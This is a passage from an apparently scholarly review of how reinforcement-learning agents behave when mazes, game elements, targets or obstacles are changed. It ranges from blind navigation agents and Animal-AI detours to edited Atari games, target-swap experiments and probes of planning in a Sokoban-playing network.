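They ran the silencing experiment in the open arena, where no shortcut could open and no route could close. In Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, Banino calls the work a proof of principle that "grid cells are used for taking shortcuts". The evidence for that claim is therefore the comparison between agents in the shortcut mazes. The comparison supports it fairly well, since the place-cell agent had perfect information about its own position and still missed the new corridor. Silencing the same units in the shortcut mazes would have been a more direct test.

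### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

An agent with a camera may take a shortcut just because it sees a gap. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ruled this out in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* by training agents that could not see. The agents moved through 3D scans of real houses and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. They had no collision sensor, so they had to infer that they had hit a wall when a step forward fell short.

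The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never entered. They had encountered walls in training, but every test layout was new, so they regularly had to get around barriers whose locations they could not have memorized.

Training in many houses was essential for this. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest paths, much like the lookup table, and succeeded every time there but failed every time in new houses. The agents trained in many houses learned to follow walls, even though the reward favoured quick routes.

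A simple hand-written rule can do even better without a map. The Bug algorithm heads straight for the goal, follows any wall it hits until it can get past, and then heads for the goal again. When Wijmans and colleagues told it whether to turn left or right at each wall, it reached the goal every time. The rule adds little more than wall-following to the compass, but that is enough to get it out of a U-shaped trap.

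Wijmans and colleagues also scored the agents on path length. They divided the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counted failures as zero, and averaged the results. The blind agents scored 62.9%, compared with 46% for the Bug algorithm, which follows walls and was helped to choose the right direction every time. So the agents had learned something better than wall-following, even when the wall-follower has that help.

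The agents also relied heavily on memory. When the researchers limited an agent's memory to the current step, its success rate fell to nearly zero. The success rate kept rising with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. These agents had trained with unlimited memory, so the near-total failure may partly reflect suddenly losing memory they had learned to depend on. But agents trained to use only the last 256 steps also did worse than those without a limit.

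To see what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment on chimpanzees. In the original, a person carried each chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's route. Wijmans and colleagues had an agent travel from a start to a goal, copied its final memory into a second agent, the probe, and sent the probe from the same start to the same goal. They had trained the probe to use such memories in other houses, so its only prior information about the test house was the copied memory.

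The probe's paths scored 85.0%, against 62.9% for the original agent. Probes given an empty memory, or the memory of an untrained network that was led along the same path, scored about 13 points lower than the probe with the real memory, at roughly 72%. So the inherited information accounts for about 13 of the 22 points gained. The rest probably reflects differences between the two agents' training.

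Thirteen points is still a large benefit, and it was about the same when the probe travelled from the goal back to the start. The memory therefore can't be just a list of actions to replay. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan around the agent's path from its memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the open area it shared with the real plan by the total area open in either one. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% using an untrained network's memory. The map was rough, and part of it came from general knowledge of houses. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

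The agents also tended to forget loops in their paths. Wijmans and colleagues could recover an agent's past positions less accurately when it had been on an excursion that led back to roughly the same place. They think this partly explains the shortcuts, since a probe that inherits a memory of the path without its loops will take a shorter route even without planning over a map. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because probes also cut through parts of the house that the first agent had not visited.

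The houses did not change between the two trips, so the shortcuts the probe took had been open all along. The experiment therefore did not test a newly opened shortcut or a newly closed route. Closing a doorway on the remembered path before the probe set out would make it a blocked-route test. The inherited memory would then be wrong about that doorway, and the probe would have to discover this by running into the new wall.

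These results may also depend on the agents being blind. When the researchers tried to recover floor plans from the memories of agents with depth cameras, they found no convincing evidence of maps. They suspect that agents with sight can solve the task in easier ways, which would make maps less likely in the camera-equipped agents that most other experiments use.

### Detour tasks in Animal-AI

The Animal-AI environment recreates laboratory tests of animal cognition in a simulated 3D arena with food, walls, ramps and tunnels. Its agents usually see a low-resolution image from their own position. Entrants in a 2019 competition built agents without seeing the tests. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments* (Lehuger and Crosby, 2021) reports that the best entrant solved 12 of the 36 detour tasks and that the top ten solved 12% on average.

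Some of these tasks use walls in the shape of an X. The agent starts in one of the four spaces between the arms and the food is in another, so the agent must travel to the end of an arm before it can turn towards the food. Longer arms take it further from the food. The U-shaped barrier poses the same difficulty, but transparent walls can add the inhibition problem seen in animals, which must resist moving straight towards food they can see.

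Lehuger and Crosby trained agents specifically for X-shaped mazes. Agents rarely reach the food by chance, so the researchers added a small curiosity reward, which the agent earned when it failed to predict what it would see next. The agents first practised 40 simple tasks, such as approaching food and avoiding walls, and then trained for 2.5 million steps on 18 variations of the X-maze. In preliminary experiments, an agent without the curiosity reward could not complete the X-maze training.

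The prediction worked on a compressed version of each image, and the researchers compared three ways of compressing it. The best type of agent solved 93.6% of the training tasks and 46.2% of the detour tests. The other two types solved 38.2% and 29.1% of the detour tests.

The tests included opaque walls and half-height transparent walls, neither of which had appeared in training, so they are the clearest test of added obstacles in these three bodies of work. The best agents solved some tasks containing objects they had never encountered. However, the 46.2% figure combines familiar and unfamiliar barriers, so it doesn't measure how often the agents got round a new kind of wall.

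This score is also hard to compare with the best competition entrant's 12 out of 36 (33%). Lehuger and Crosby's test set had 24 tasks, made up of eight arenas in three variations each. The competition entrants did not know that X-mazes would appear, and they had to prepare their agents for many other kinds of test as well.

The most recent of these results come from *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on all 900 tasks (300 basic tasks in three variations each). One agent used PPO and another used DreamerV3, a newer algorithm that learns to predict how its environment responds and trains its policy on those predictions. The paper compared these two agents with the top two competition entrants, Trrrrr and ironbar, and with children aged six to ten who had played some of the tasks. The odds in the table are the ratio of passes to failures,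 relative to the same ratio for an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Place among 64 entrants | Odds of passing, relative to random |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Not ranked | 47.2 |
| Trrrrr | 1st | 22.1 |
| ironbar | 2nd | 21.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 25th | 6.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 27th | 6.2 |
| Random actions | 60th | 1 |
| PPO | 61st | 0.6 |

The places from DreamerV3 down are those the agents would have taken had they entered, and PPO's odds did not differ significantly from chance.

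DreamerV3's result is weaker than its ranking suggests. Voudouris and colleagues trained it and PPO on one variation of every task, so they had practised a third of the test tasks, and the rest were closely related. The barriers were therefore familiar to both agents. Trrrrr and ironbar did much better even though their developers had never seen the tests. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap, since ironbar trained for 20 million steps and DreamerV3 for 25 million. Both competition agents used customised versions of PPO with specially designed training tasks, which suggests the choice of training tasks mattered a great deal.

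The 2025 results are the latest for the whole test set, but they include no separate score for detours, so Lehuger and Crosby's 46.2% is still the most recent detour figure of the three. The detour tasks belong to a level called Static Obstacles, which is not among the four levels where Voudouris and colleagues found that DreamerV3 scored above chance. All these agents are small and specialised compared with the leading AI systems of 2026, so their low scores don't show what those systems could do.

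DreamerV3 also did only slightly better than the agent with hand-written rules. In a simpler food-gathering task, such an agent was programmed to head for any food it detected and, when stuck, to move forward to the left or right at random until it was moving freely again. This is essentially the compass with a random way of getting unstuck. Its target is food, because the researchers wrote that into its rules, yet it still fails many of the tests. A learned agent with a similar score could be pursuing food just as consistently, so its failures are weak evidence about what its goal is.

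## Game-playing agents when one element of the game is changed

Maze experiments often give the agent a whole new layout, but in a video game an experimenter can change one element, such as the position of one enemy, and keep everything else the same. If the agent then plays much worse, its play must have depended on that element in some way.

### One filled segment in Amidar

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tests agents on Amidar, an Atari game much like Pac-Man, with one element of the game changed. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time it travels along each one. The aim is to fill in all the segments, and touching any of the five enemies ends the game.

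Their agent was a deep Q-network, which works like the Q-learner described earlier except that a neural network estimates the value of each action from the last few screen images. In one demonstration, the researchers filled in a single segment before the game began and changed nothing else. This put the level slightly closer to completion, yet the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

To classify such situations, Witty and colleagues divided the game's possible states into three classes. A state is everything about the game at one moment, including where the player and enemies are and which segments are filled.

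- On-policy states are those the agent itself meets, with more than a tiny probability, when it follows its learned policy from the usual start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other way of playing would reach from the same start.
- Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no way of playing leads to them from the usual start.

The Amidar board with one segment already filled is unreachable because segments normally fill only when the player travels along them, and the player hasn't moved yet. A screen of random pixels fits none of the classes because the rules don't define what would happen next.

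An agent can do well in on-policy states just by repeating what worked in training. It may also have visited many off-policy states while exploring, and an outside tester often has no training record to check. Testing the agent in unreachable states avoids this problem because it can't have visited them during training.

The researchers produced off-policy states in three ways, each after 100 to 900 steps of play. They made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, a forced deviation like those that other researchers have used on route-predicting networks. They also had it take over games that people had started, or games that a different trained agent had started. For unreachable states, they built their own version of Amidar and edited the board before play began. They then trained separate agents on each kind of edit, to see how well an agent could do there:

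| Edit before play | Reward of agents trained on the edit, relative to the original agent |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |
| Fill one to four segments | 77% |
| Shift one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The last figure is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier, and it makes that edit a poor test. The other figures show that the edited games were still quite playable.

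Witty and colleagues used two measures. Total reward is what the agent collects from a state onwards. Value-estimate error compares the network's own forecast with what happens:

error(s) = v̂(s) − v(s)

Here v̂(s) is the future reward the network predicts from state s, and v(s) is the average future reward its policy earns from that state. If the network predicts 50 and the agent earns 5 on average, the error is 45. The second measure is useful because a low total may only mean that the agent started in a bad state, in which case an accurate network would also predict a low total.

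The original agent did worst when the researchers filled segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still and often completed no segments before the game ended. Filling four segments removes less than 5% of those on the board, which is too few to explain the drop.

The network also overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in the ordinary game were small and centred on zero. The overestimates were largest where the reward was lowest. This is partly because the error is the forecast minus the reward the agent earns, so it rises when the reward falls and the forecast stays the same.

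The researchers then compared activity in the network's last layer with its activity during training. The difference was largest for the filled segments and moved starts, so the network was not simply representing these states as familiar ones.

Longer training made the agent slightly more brittle, while some smaller networks performed a little better. More varied training helped most. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as high as the original agent, both on the edited boards and when games started from positions human players had reached.

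This makes sense because the ordinary training varied so little. Every game began from the same position and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so the agent could score well by learning responses to a familiar series of screens. A segment filled in at the start stays on the screen, so no later screen quite matches the ones the agent saw in training.

### Testing a stated hypothesis

Some of the same researchers later stated a hypothesis about an agent before editing the variable that would test it. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Breakout so they could pause a game, change any part of it and resume. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks, scoring points for each brick the ball breaks. The better of their two agents averaged 777 points out of a possible 864.

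Foley and colleagues tested the well-known claim that Breakout agents deliberately dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball gets trapped above them and breaks many quickly. They removed all but one brick from a column and timed how long the agent took to hit the last one, then repeated this for every brick. An agent that aims for tunnels should have finished any of them quickly, but each agent kept sending the ball to the same part of the screen, regardless of where the bricks were. This was the right-hand side for the agent trained for 10 million steps and the centre column for the one trained for 50 million.

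The agents did better when the researchers launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which the agents had not seen at the start of a game. The better agent cleared the level at least once from every angle except the horizontal ones, where the ball never reaches a brick. But when the ball was launched vertically, the agent sometimes kept it bouncing straight up and down off the middle of the paddle without making progress. This looks more like keeping the ball in play than trying to clear the bricks, and Foley and colleagues mention that their agents may have learned only to survive.

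In a second paper, *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested whether an Amidar agent had learned to avoid enemies. They replaced the enemies' fixed timetable with other movement rules, including one that made them chase the player on sight, and placed all the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, but only because it used the jump button early on to get past them. Without the button, it died quickly under every rule except the timetable from training. It had probably memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

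They also removed two of the three shields in Space Invaders to see whether the agent would hide behind the remaining one more often. The agent didn't change where it stood. However, random actions score fairly well in their version of the game, so the agent may never have needed the shields.

### A wall in the middle of Breakout

A year before the Amidar study, in *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) added a wall to the middle of the screen in Breakout, so the player had to aim the ball around it to hit the bricks. In another version, they raised the paddle by a few pixels. In a third, the bricks formed a small group that reappeared somewhere else each time the ball hit it.

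Their Schema Network learns cause-and-effect rules, such as what happens when the ball hits the paddle, and works backwards from a possible reward to the actions that would produce it. They compared it with A3C, the algorithm behind one of Banino and colleagues' comparison agents. The Schema Network received a list of objects instead of a raw image, so they gave one version of A3C the same information.

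| Average score | Raised paddle | Middle wall | Moving bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | 0.60 | 9.55 | 6.83 |
| A3C, image and objects | 11.10 | 8.00 | 6.88 |
| Schema Network | 41.42 | 35.22 | 21.38 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.33 in standard Breakout, so the wall barely lowered its score. The network is designed to plan towards reward, so its result helps validate the test by showing that a system that pursues reward can get the ball past the wall without further training.

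The A3C scores are harder to interpret. Kansky and colleagues don't report how the same agents scored in standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much the edits lowered their scores. The agents had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what is common in later Atari studies, so they may never have been very good at the game.

### Newer agents on simplified games

Later experiments used agents that were clearly competent before the edit. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to edit the original Atari games, whose source code is not public, by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) then used this method mainly to make games easier. A drop in score after an edit that makes a game harder may only reflect the added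 difficulty, but difficulty can't explain a drop when people find the edited game easier.

They tested agents from six learning algorithms on 17 games. The table shows scores for four of the algorithms before and after some of the edits. DQN is an earlier form of the network in the Amidar study, PPO is the algorithm behind the Breakout agents in *TOYBOX*, IMPALA uses a more complex network, and i-DQN dates from 2025.

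| Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player looks like a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 666 → 529 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,667 → 328 |
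| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 |

The Freeway result is the most surprising, since the task is to get a chicken across a road and the cars had stopped moving. The effect depended on how the cars were stopped. When they were stopped at the edge, PPO scored 39, more than in the original game. Some other simplifications also raised scores. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000.

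To compare agents with people, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play and calculated the relative change:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the player's score in the original game and R is the score of random play, while M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the edited game. A change of −100% means the player does no better than random play in the edited game.

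About 130 people each played one of 15 games and then an edited version of it. Their scores rose in 13 of the games, and fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse. The agents could not learn during the test, whereas people always played the edited version last. Practice may therefore account for part of people's improvement, but probably not for most of the gap between people and agents.

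Researchers still test agents on edited games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games, including Amidar and Breakout, and tested them on edited versions from HackAtari. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a set of editable Atari-style games, still describes generalization as a central challenge.

### Whether the agents were trying to finish the level

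When one segment was already filled, the Amidar agent mostly stood still instead of carrying on with the other 87. This counts against saying that its goal was to finish the level. We can predict its behaviour better by saying only that it had learned responses to familiar screens, since we would then expect it to break down on unfamiliar ones. The Freeway agents that stopped crossing an easier road are a similar case.

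An agent that fails these tests may still have the goal but no longer recognize what is on the screen, just as someone who wants to cross a room can fail if the lights go out. This is probably true of the Breakout test with the red paddle and ball, which changed only the colours. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects rather than raw images, and colour changes had very little effect on them.

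However, the same agents still lost much of their score on most edits that changed gameplay. Object information didn't help A3C get the ball past the middle wall either, so perception problems can't explain all of these failures. They remain a reasonable explanation for the Amidar agent's failures, because its internal activity on the filled boards was unlike anything from training. Testing a version of that agent that takes a list of objects as input would be a good way to check.

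The other reply is that the agent lacks the skill the edited game requires. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who has to climb to her joey, but she also scores by punching enemies. Agents tend to learn to punch rather than to reach the joey, so they fail when the enemies are removed. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents directly on the version without enemies, and these agents also scored zero, while people averaged 12,200. This is a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' definition.

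This reply is weaker for Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, where PPO agents trained on the edited versions did about as well as other PPO agents did on the originals. PPO can evidently learn the skills the edited versions require, though an agent trained only on the original game may not have learned them.

In Pong, too, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a wrong belief. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to use its position to place their own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent could be trying to return the ball and have a bad estimate of where it is. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the 2024 study, PPO fell to −12.6 in the edited game, close to the −12.2 that people scored, so the drop doesn't show that the agent plays worse than a beginner.

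Both replies are compatible with the agents having had the goal of finishing the level, but neither is evidence that they did. Most of these failures don't look like pursuit of a proxy goal either, because an agent that stands still after one edit isn't competently pursuing anything. Most of these agents also lacked the varied training that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization.

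## Targets moved during an episode

In the edited games, researchers changed the surroundings or the rules while the objective stayed the same. Moving the target is a more direct way to find out what an agent is heading for, but the meaning of the result depends on when the target moves and whether the agent can see it happen. Three tests are easy to confuse:

- In a visible move, the target changes position during an episode while the agent can observe it.
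- In a hidden move, the target changes position during an episode while it is out of the agent's sight.
- In a move between episodes, the target is already somewhere new when the agent starts. Langosco and colleagues' experiments with moved coins in the game CoinRun are of this kind.

Researchers can also redirect an agent by editing its internal activity, which moves nothing in the environment.

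The test is easiest to pass when the agent can see the target move. Suppose the target on the seven-by-seven grid jumps from column 7, row 4 to column 2, row 7 after the agent's third step. The compass reads the target's position at every step, so it turns and reaches the target in six more steps. The search takes the same six steps, and the lookup table continues to the old square. A pass therefore shows that the agent's movement depends on the target's visible position, but a reactive policy can pass without memory or planning.

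In a hidden move, the compass has no target position. An agent that heads for the place where it last saw the target must have stored that location somehow. The tester has to vary the target's original position between episodes, because otherwise an agent that goes to the usual square out of habit would behave the same way.

Moving the target out of the agent's sight doesn't change the agent's next action, whether or not it has a memory, because nothing it has observed is different, so an unchanged action is not evidence of memory. An agent shows memory by heading for the target's old location, and its behaviour after finding that location empty shows how it deals with the change.

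### The digger wasp

The classic example of rigid behaviour comes from digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that the engineer Wooldridge published in 1963, one wasp did this forty times. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous in cognitive science as an example of purely mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent.

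*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to an 1879 report by the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the inspection forty times, but he also found a colony of the same species in which the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American wasp that repeated the inspection four times on one day and seven times on another, but on both days she finally dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source mentions it immediately after Fabre's.

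Jane Brockmann published the most systematic version in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to 15 positions between 2 and 8 cm from the entrance. Twelve repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The inspection may also be useful. Walter Teschner observed that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they can skip it only by learning to turn somewhere else. Brockmann thought the repetition helped keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow. Keijzer concludes that the evidence has always been mixed and doesn't support the claim that wasp behaviour is completely fixed.

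The story is also an odd example of failing to cope with a moved target, because the wasp usually corrects for the move by finding the cricket and bringing it back. She repeats only the inspection, and Brockmann's wasps always pulled the prey in once Brockmann stopped moving it. A count of repetitions therefore captures the rigid inspection but not the flexible retrieval.

### Objects that swap places

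In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) compared how trained networks behaved after visible and hidden target moves, although their main aim was to train a second network to predict such agents' behavior. The agents acted in mazes of 11 by 11 squares with up to six randomly placed walls. Each maze contained a subgoal and four other objects, also in random positions. An agent earned a reward for reaching the subgoal and another for then reaching its preferred object, such as the blue one. Reaching any of the four objects ended the episode.

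The agents could see only a five-by-five window of squares around them. Some were reactive, meaning they had no memory. They explored by following walls, always keeping to the left or always to the right, and took objects as they came across them. They could follow a target that moved within their window but couldn't return to one they had seen earlier, so the researchers used agents with memory for the main test.

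When an agent reached the subgoal, the four objects had a one in ten chance of instantly swapping positions. To control what the agent had seen, the researchers built mazes in which it first saw its preferred object and then had to move away from it to reach the subgoal. They varied the length of this forced path, so the object's original position was sometimes still visible when the objects swapped and sometimes not.

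They then measured how much the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back towards the object's original position. When that position was within two squares, the probability dropped sharply. When it was further away, the agent was as likely as before to turn back, even though the object was no longer there.

The second result was inevitable because the agents had no information about the hidden swap. Better evidence for memory is that they tended to turn back at all, in mazes where the object's position varied. Rabinowitz and colleagues had also trained the agents to report where each object was, and after a hidden swap they still reported the old positions. These reports came from the same memory that the policy used, but did not influence its actions. The extra training may also have encouraged the agents to remember positions they would otherwise have forgotten.

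The agents corrected their course later in the episode, once they had a chance to discover the change. Swaps had also occurred during training, so the agents may have been repeating a practised response to a missing object rather than replanning. A stricter test would train them without swaps and introduce the first one at test time.

Visible swaps did not always produce an immediate response either. In one example, an agent's preferred object appeared just above it, but its probability of moving up increased only slightly. On the next step the agent adjusted strongly, and in simulated continuations it almost always went back for the object. A tester who looked only at the first action would have underestimated how well the agent tracked its target. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that agents with a wide view can wait because the object stays visible for longer.

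### Many routes without replanning

An agent can also cope with a change because it never settled on one way of doing the task. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning encourages this by rewarding an agent for keeping its actions varied. It maximizes the expected value of

Σ [r(s, a) + α H(a | s)]

over an episode. Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and H(a | s) is the entropy of the policy's choice in that state, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. The entropy coefficient α sets how much this variety counts.

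Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal with nothing in the way. At test time, they placed a row of three small blocks roughly halfway between the puck's starting point and the goal. The agent trained with standard reinforcement learning almost always hit the blocks, while the maximum-entropy agent often got the puck past them. They attribute this to the maximum-entropy agent's use of many routes, some of which the blocks did not obstruct.

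An agent in the grid can sometimes reach the target without replanning. There are seven shortest routes from the start to the target, one for each column in which the agent could take its single step up. A wall in column 4, row 3 blocks four of them, so an agent that picks one of the seven at random before setting out, with no information about walls, has a three in seven chance of getting through. The U-shaped barrier blocks all seven, so the same agent would never get past it.

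The variation in a policy's actions can still be more than random noise. In another test, the agent had to cross an area containing regions with high penalties. The maximum-entropy policy acted predictably near those regions and varied its actions later, when it was safer to do so. It often got round a new L-shaped obstacle, while the standard policy always hit it. Adding random noise to the standard policy's actions could also get the agent round the obstacle, but only by taking it into the high-penalty regions.

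The researchers then ran three tests that involved moving something:

| What they changed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the puck, in a random direction | After 20 steps | Only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with larger moves |
| Position of a hole for a peg, with the worst shift they could find | Before the episode | Both agents coped with small shifts, only the maximum-entropy agent with 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither with more |
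| Apparent position of a button | Before the episode | The maximum-entropy agent was more robust |

The target moved only in the peg test. The puck is the object the arm pushes, and its goal did not move, so moving the puck was closer to a forced deviation. The main text describes the button test as moving the box that holds the button, but according to the appendix, the researchers altered the agent's observations to make the button appear displaced. An agent that aimed precisely at the button it observed would have missed the real one, so success in that test is not evidence of tracking a target. We would also expect the peg result if the agent's movements were spread around the hole's old position. An agent that could locate the hole wherever it was might have succeeded with shifts of more than 2 cm.

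Eysenbach and Levine also prove that maximum-entropy training with a suitably cautious version of the reward guarantees the policy a minimum level of performance across a set of changes to how the environment responds to actions. The allowed size of these changes is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode, which helps explain why a larger α made the agent more robust.

However, the size of a change depends on how much less likely it makes moves that were possible in training. A solid wall on a route the agent uses makes some of those moves impossible, so by this measure the change is infinitely large. The proof therefore doesn't cover such obstacles, and the evidence that these agents can get past them comes from the experiments.

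### New goals and obstacles in the way

When the target moves between episodes and the agent can keep learning, the test measures how quickly the agent stops going to the old location. In *One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas*, Kumar, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared several simulated agents on such a task, modelled on rodent experiments. The goal, a small spot in a square arena 1.6 metres wide, moved after every five trials.

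The actor-critic agent gradually learned how valuable each place was and which way to move from it. The schema agents instead learned coordinates for their own position, stored the goal's coordinates when they found it, and subtracted one from the other to get the direction to travel. One version stored and subtracted the coordinates with ordinary computer code, and the other used neural networks throughout.

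After some early sessions, the schema agents reached a displaced goal almost a minute sooner on the second trial than on the first. The actor-critic agent did not improve in this way, and in trials without a reward it kept returning to places where it had found the goal before. The schema agents also kept going to the wrong place unless they had a mechanism to erase a stored goal that no longer yielded a reward.

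Like the compass, the schema agents headed straight for the goal. Kumar and colleagues next put a fixed goal inside a U-shaped obstacle and started the agents from the blocked sides. The coded schema agent sometimes reached the goal early on, when its estimate of its position was still poor and its movements were close to random. It did worse as that estimate improved, because it headed directly into the barrier and stayed there. It also erased the goal when the trial ended without a reward. The neural version was noisier, which helped it do slightly better.

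Hybrid agents, which combined the actor-critic's learned movements with the schema's direction to the goal, got past the obstacle and reached the goal more reliably than the actor-critic alone. The last test combined new goals with an H-shaped obstacle. The agents first spent 50 sessions learning six goals, each signalled by its own cue, and then had one trial with each new cue and goal:

| Agent | Goal displaced in open arena: time saved by second trial | Fixed goal inside a U | New goals past the H, after one trial each |
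|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | None (−2.5 seconds) | Learned the way round | Chance |
| Schema, coded | 56 seconds | Got stuck | Chance |
| Schema, neural | 57 seconds | Improved only modestly | Chance |
| Hybrids | Not included | Learned the way round | Above chance |

An agent can therefore update its target quickly without being able to get past an obstacle, and vice versa. The hybrids needed both abilities to succeed in the last test. With six new goals, the coded hybrid averaged 1.51 standard deviations above chance and the neural hybrid 0.59.

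But the H-shaped obstacle had been in the arena for all 50 training sessions, so the hybrids were using a familiar way around it to reach new goals. An agent pursuing a proxy goal past an unfamiliar obstacle instead has an old target and a new barrier. In that situation, the hybrids would have only the direct heading and movements learned for a different layout. They would probably get stuck at first and have to learn the new way around by trial and error.

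## Replanning inside a Sokoban-playing network

In most of the experiments so far, we can only infer from an agent's movements whether it has replanned. But researchers have read the planned route from the memory of one network, trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban, and watched the route change when a wall blocked it.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game a popular test of planning.

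### A network with no built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and each update mixes a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The main version has three such layers and makes three passes, called ticks, through all of them before each move. The memory carries over from one move to the next. The network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, and it learned only from rewards, mainly for getting boxes onto targets and finishing levels.

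Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of a set of test levels, while an agent designed to simulate future moves with a learned model solved 84%. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

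To test whether the network benefits from extra computing time, researchers made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept computing, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A reactive policy would choose the same move from the same board however long it waited. But the network could have been improving its estimate of the best next move without working out a route.

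### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC network for such a route. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained their own copy of the network on boards of eight by eight squares and searched its memory for two facts about each square:

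- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and from which direction it will next do so
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction the next such push will go

Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. If the network stores these answers for the whole board, they form a map of arrows showing where the agent and the boxes will go.

The researchers read the answers with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, written g, and calculates a score for each possible answer k:

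score(k) = w(k) · g

Here w(k) is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns for that answer, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. A probe this small can't solve a Sokoban level by itself. Similar probes that received the board instead of the network's memory did far worse, so most of the information came from the network.

The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though they often contained small mistakes, mostly in the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows after every tick, so they could see how the routes developed. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow during the same tick. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once.

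The researchers then made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the decoded arrows became better predictions of what the agent and the boxes would later do. The board did not change during the wait, so the improvement must have come from the network's own processing.

They also built levels in which a greedy first move makes the level unsolvable. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick reward but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to wait three steps to do as well. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the planned path grew backward from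 the far end, and the greedy first push disappeared from the plan once the path reached the mouth. A search that extends its routes a few squares at a time would behave this way.

### When the planned route fails

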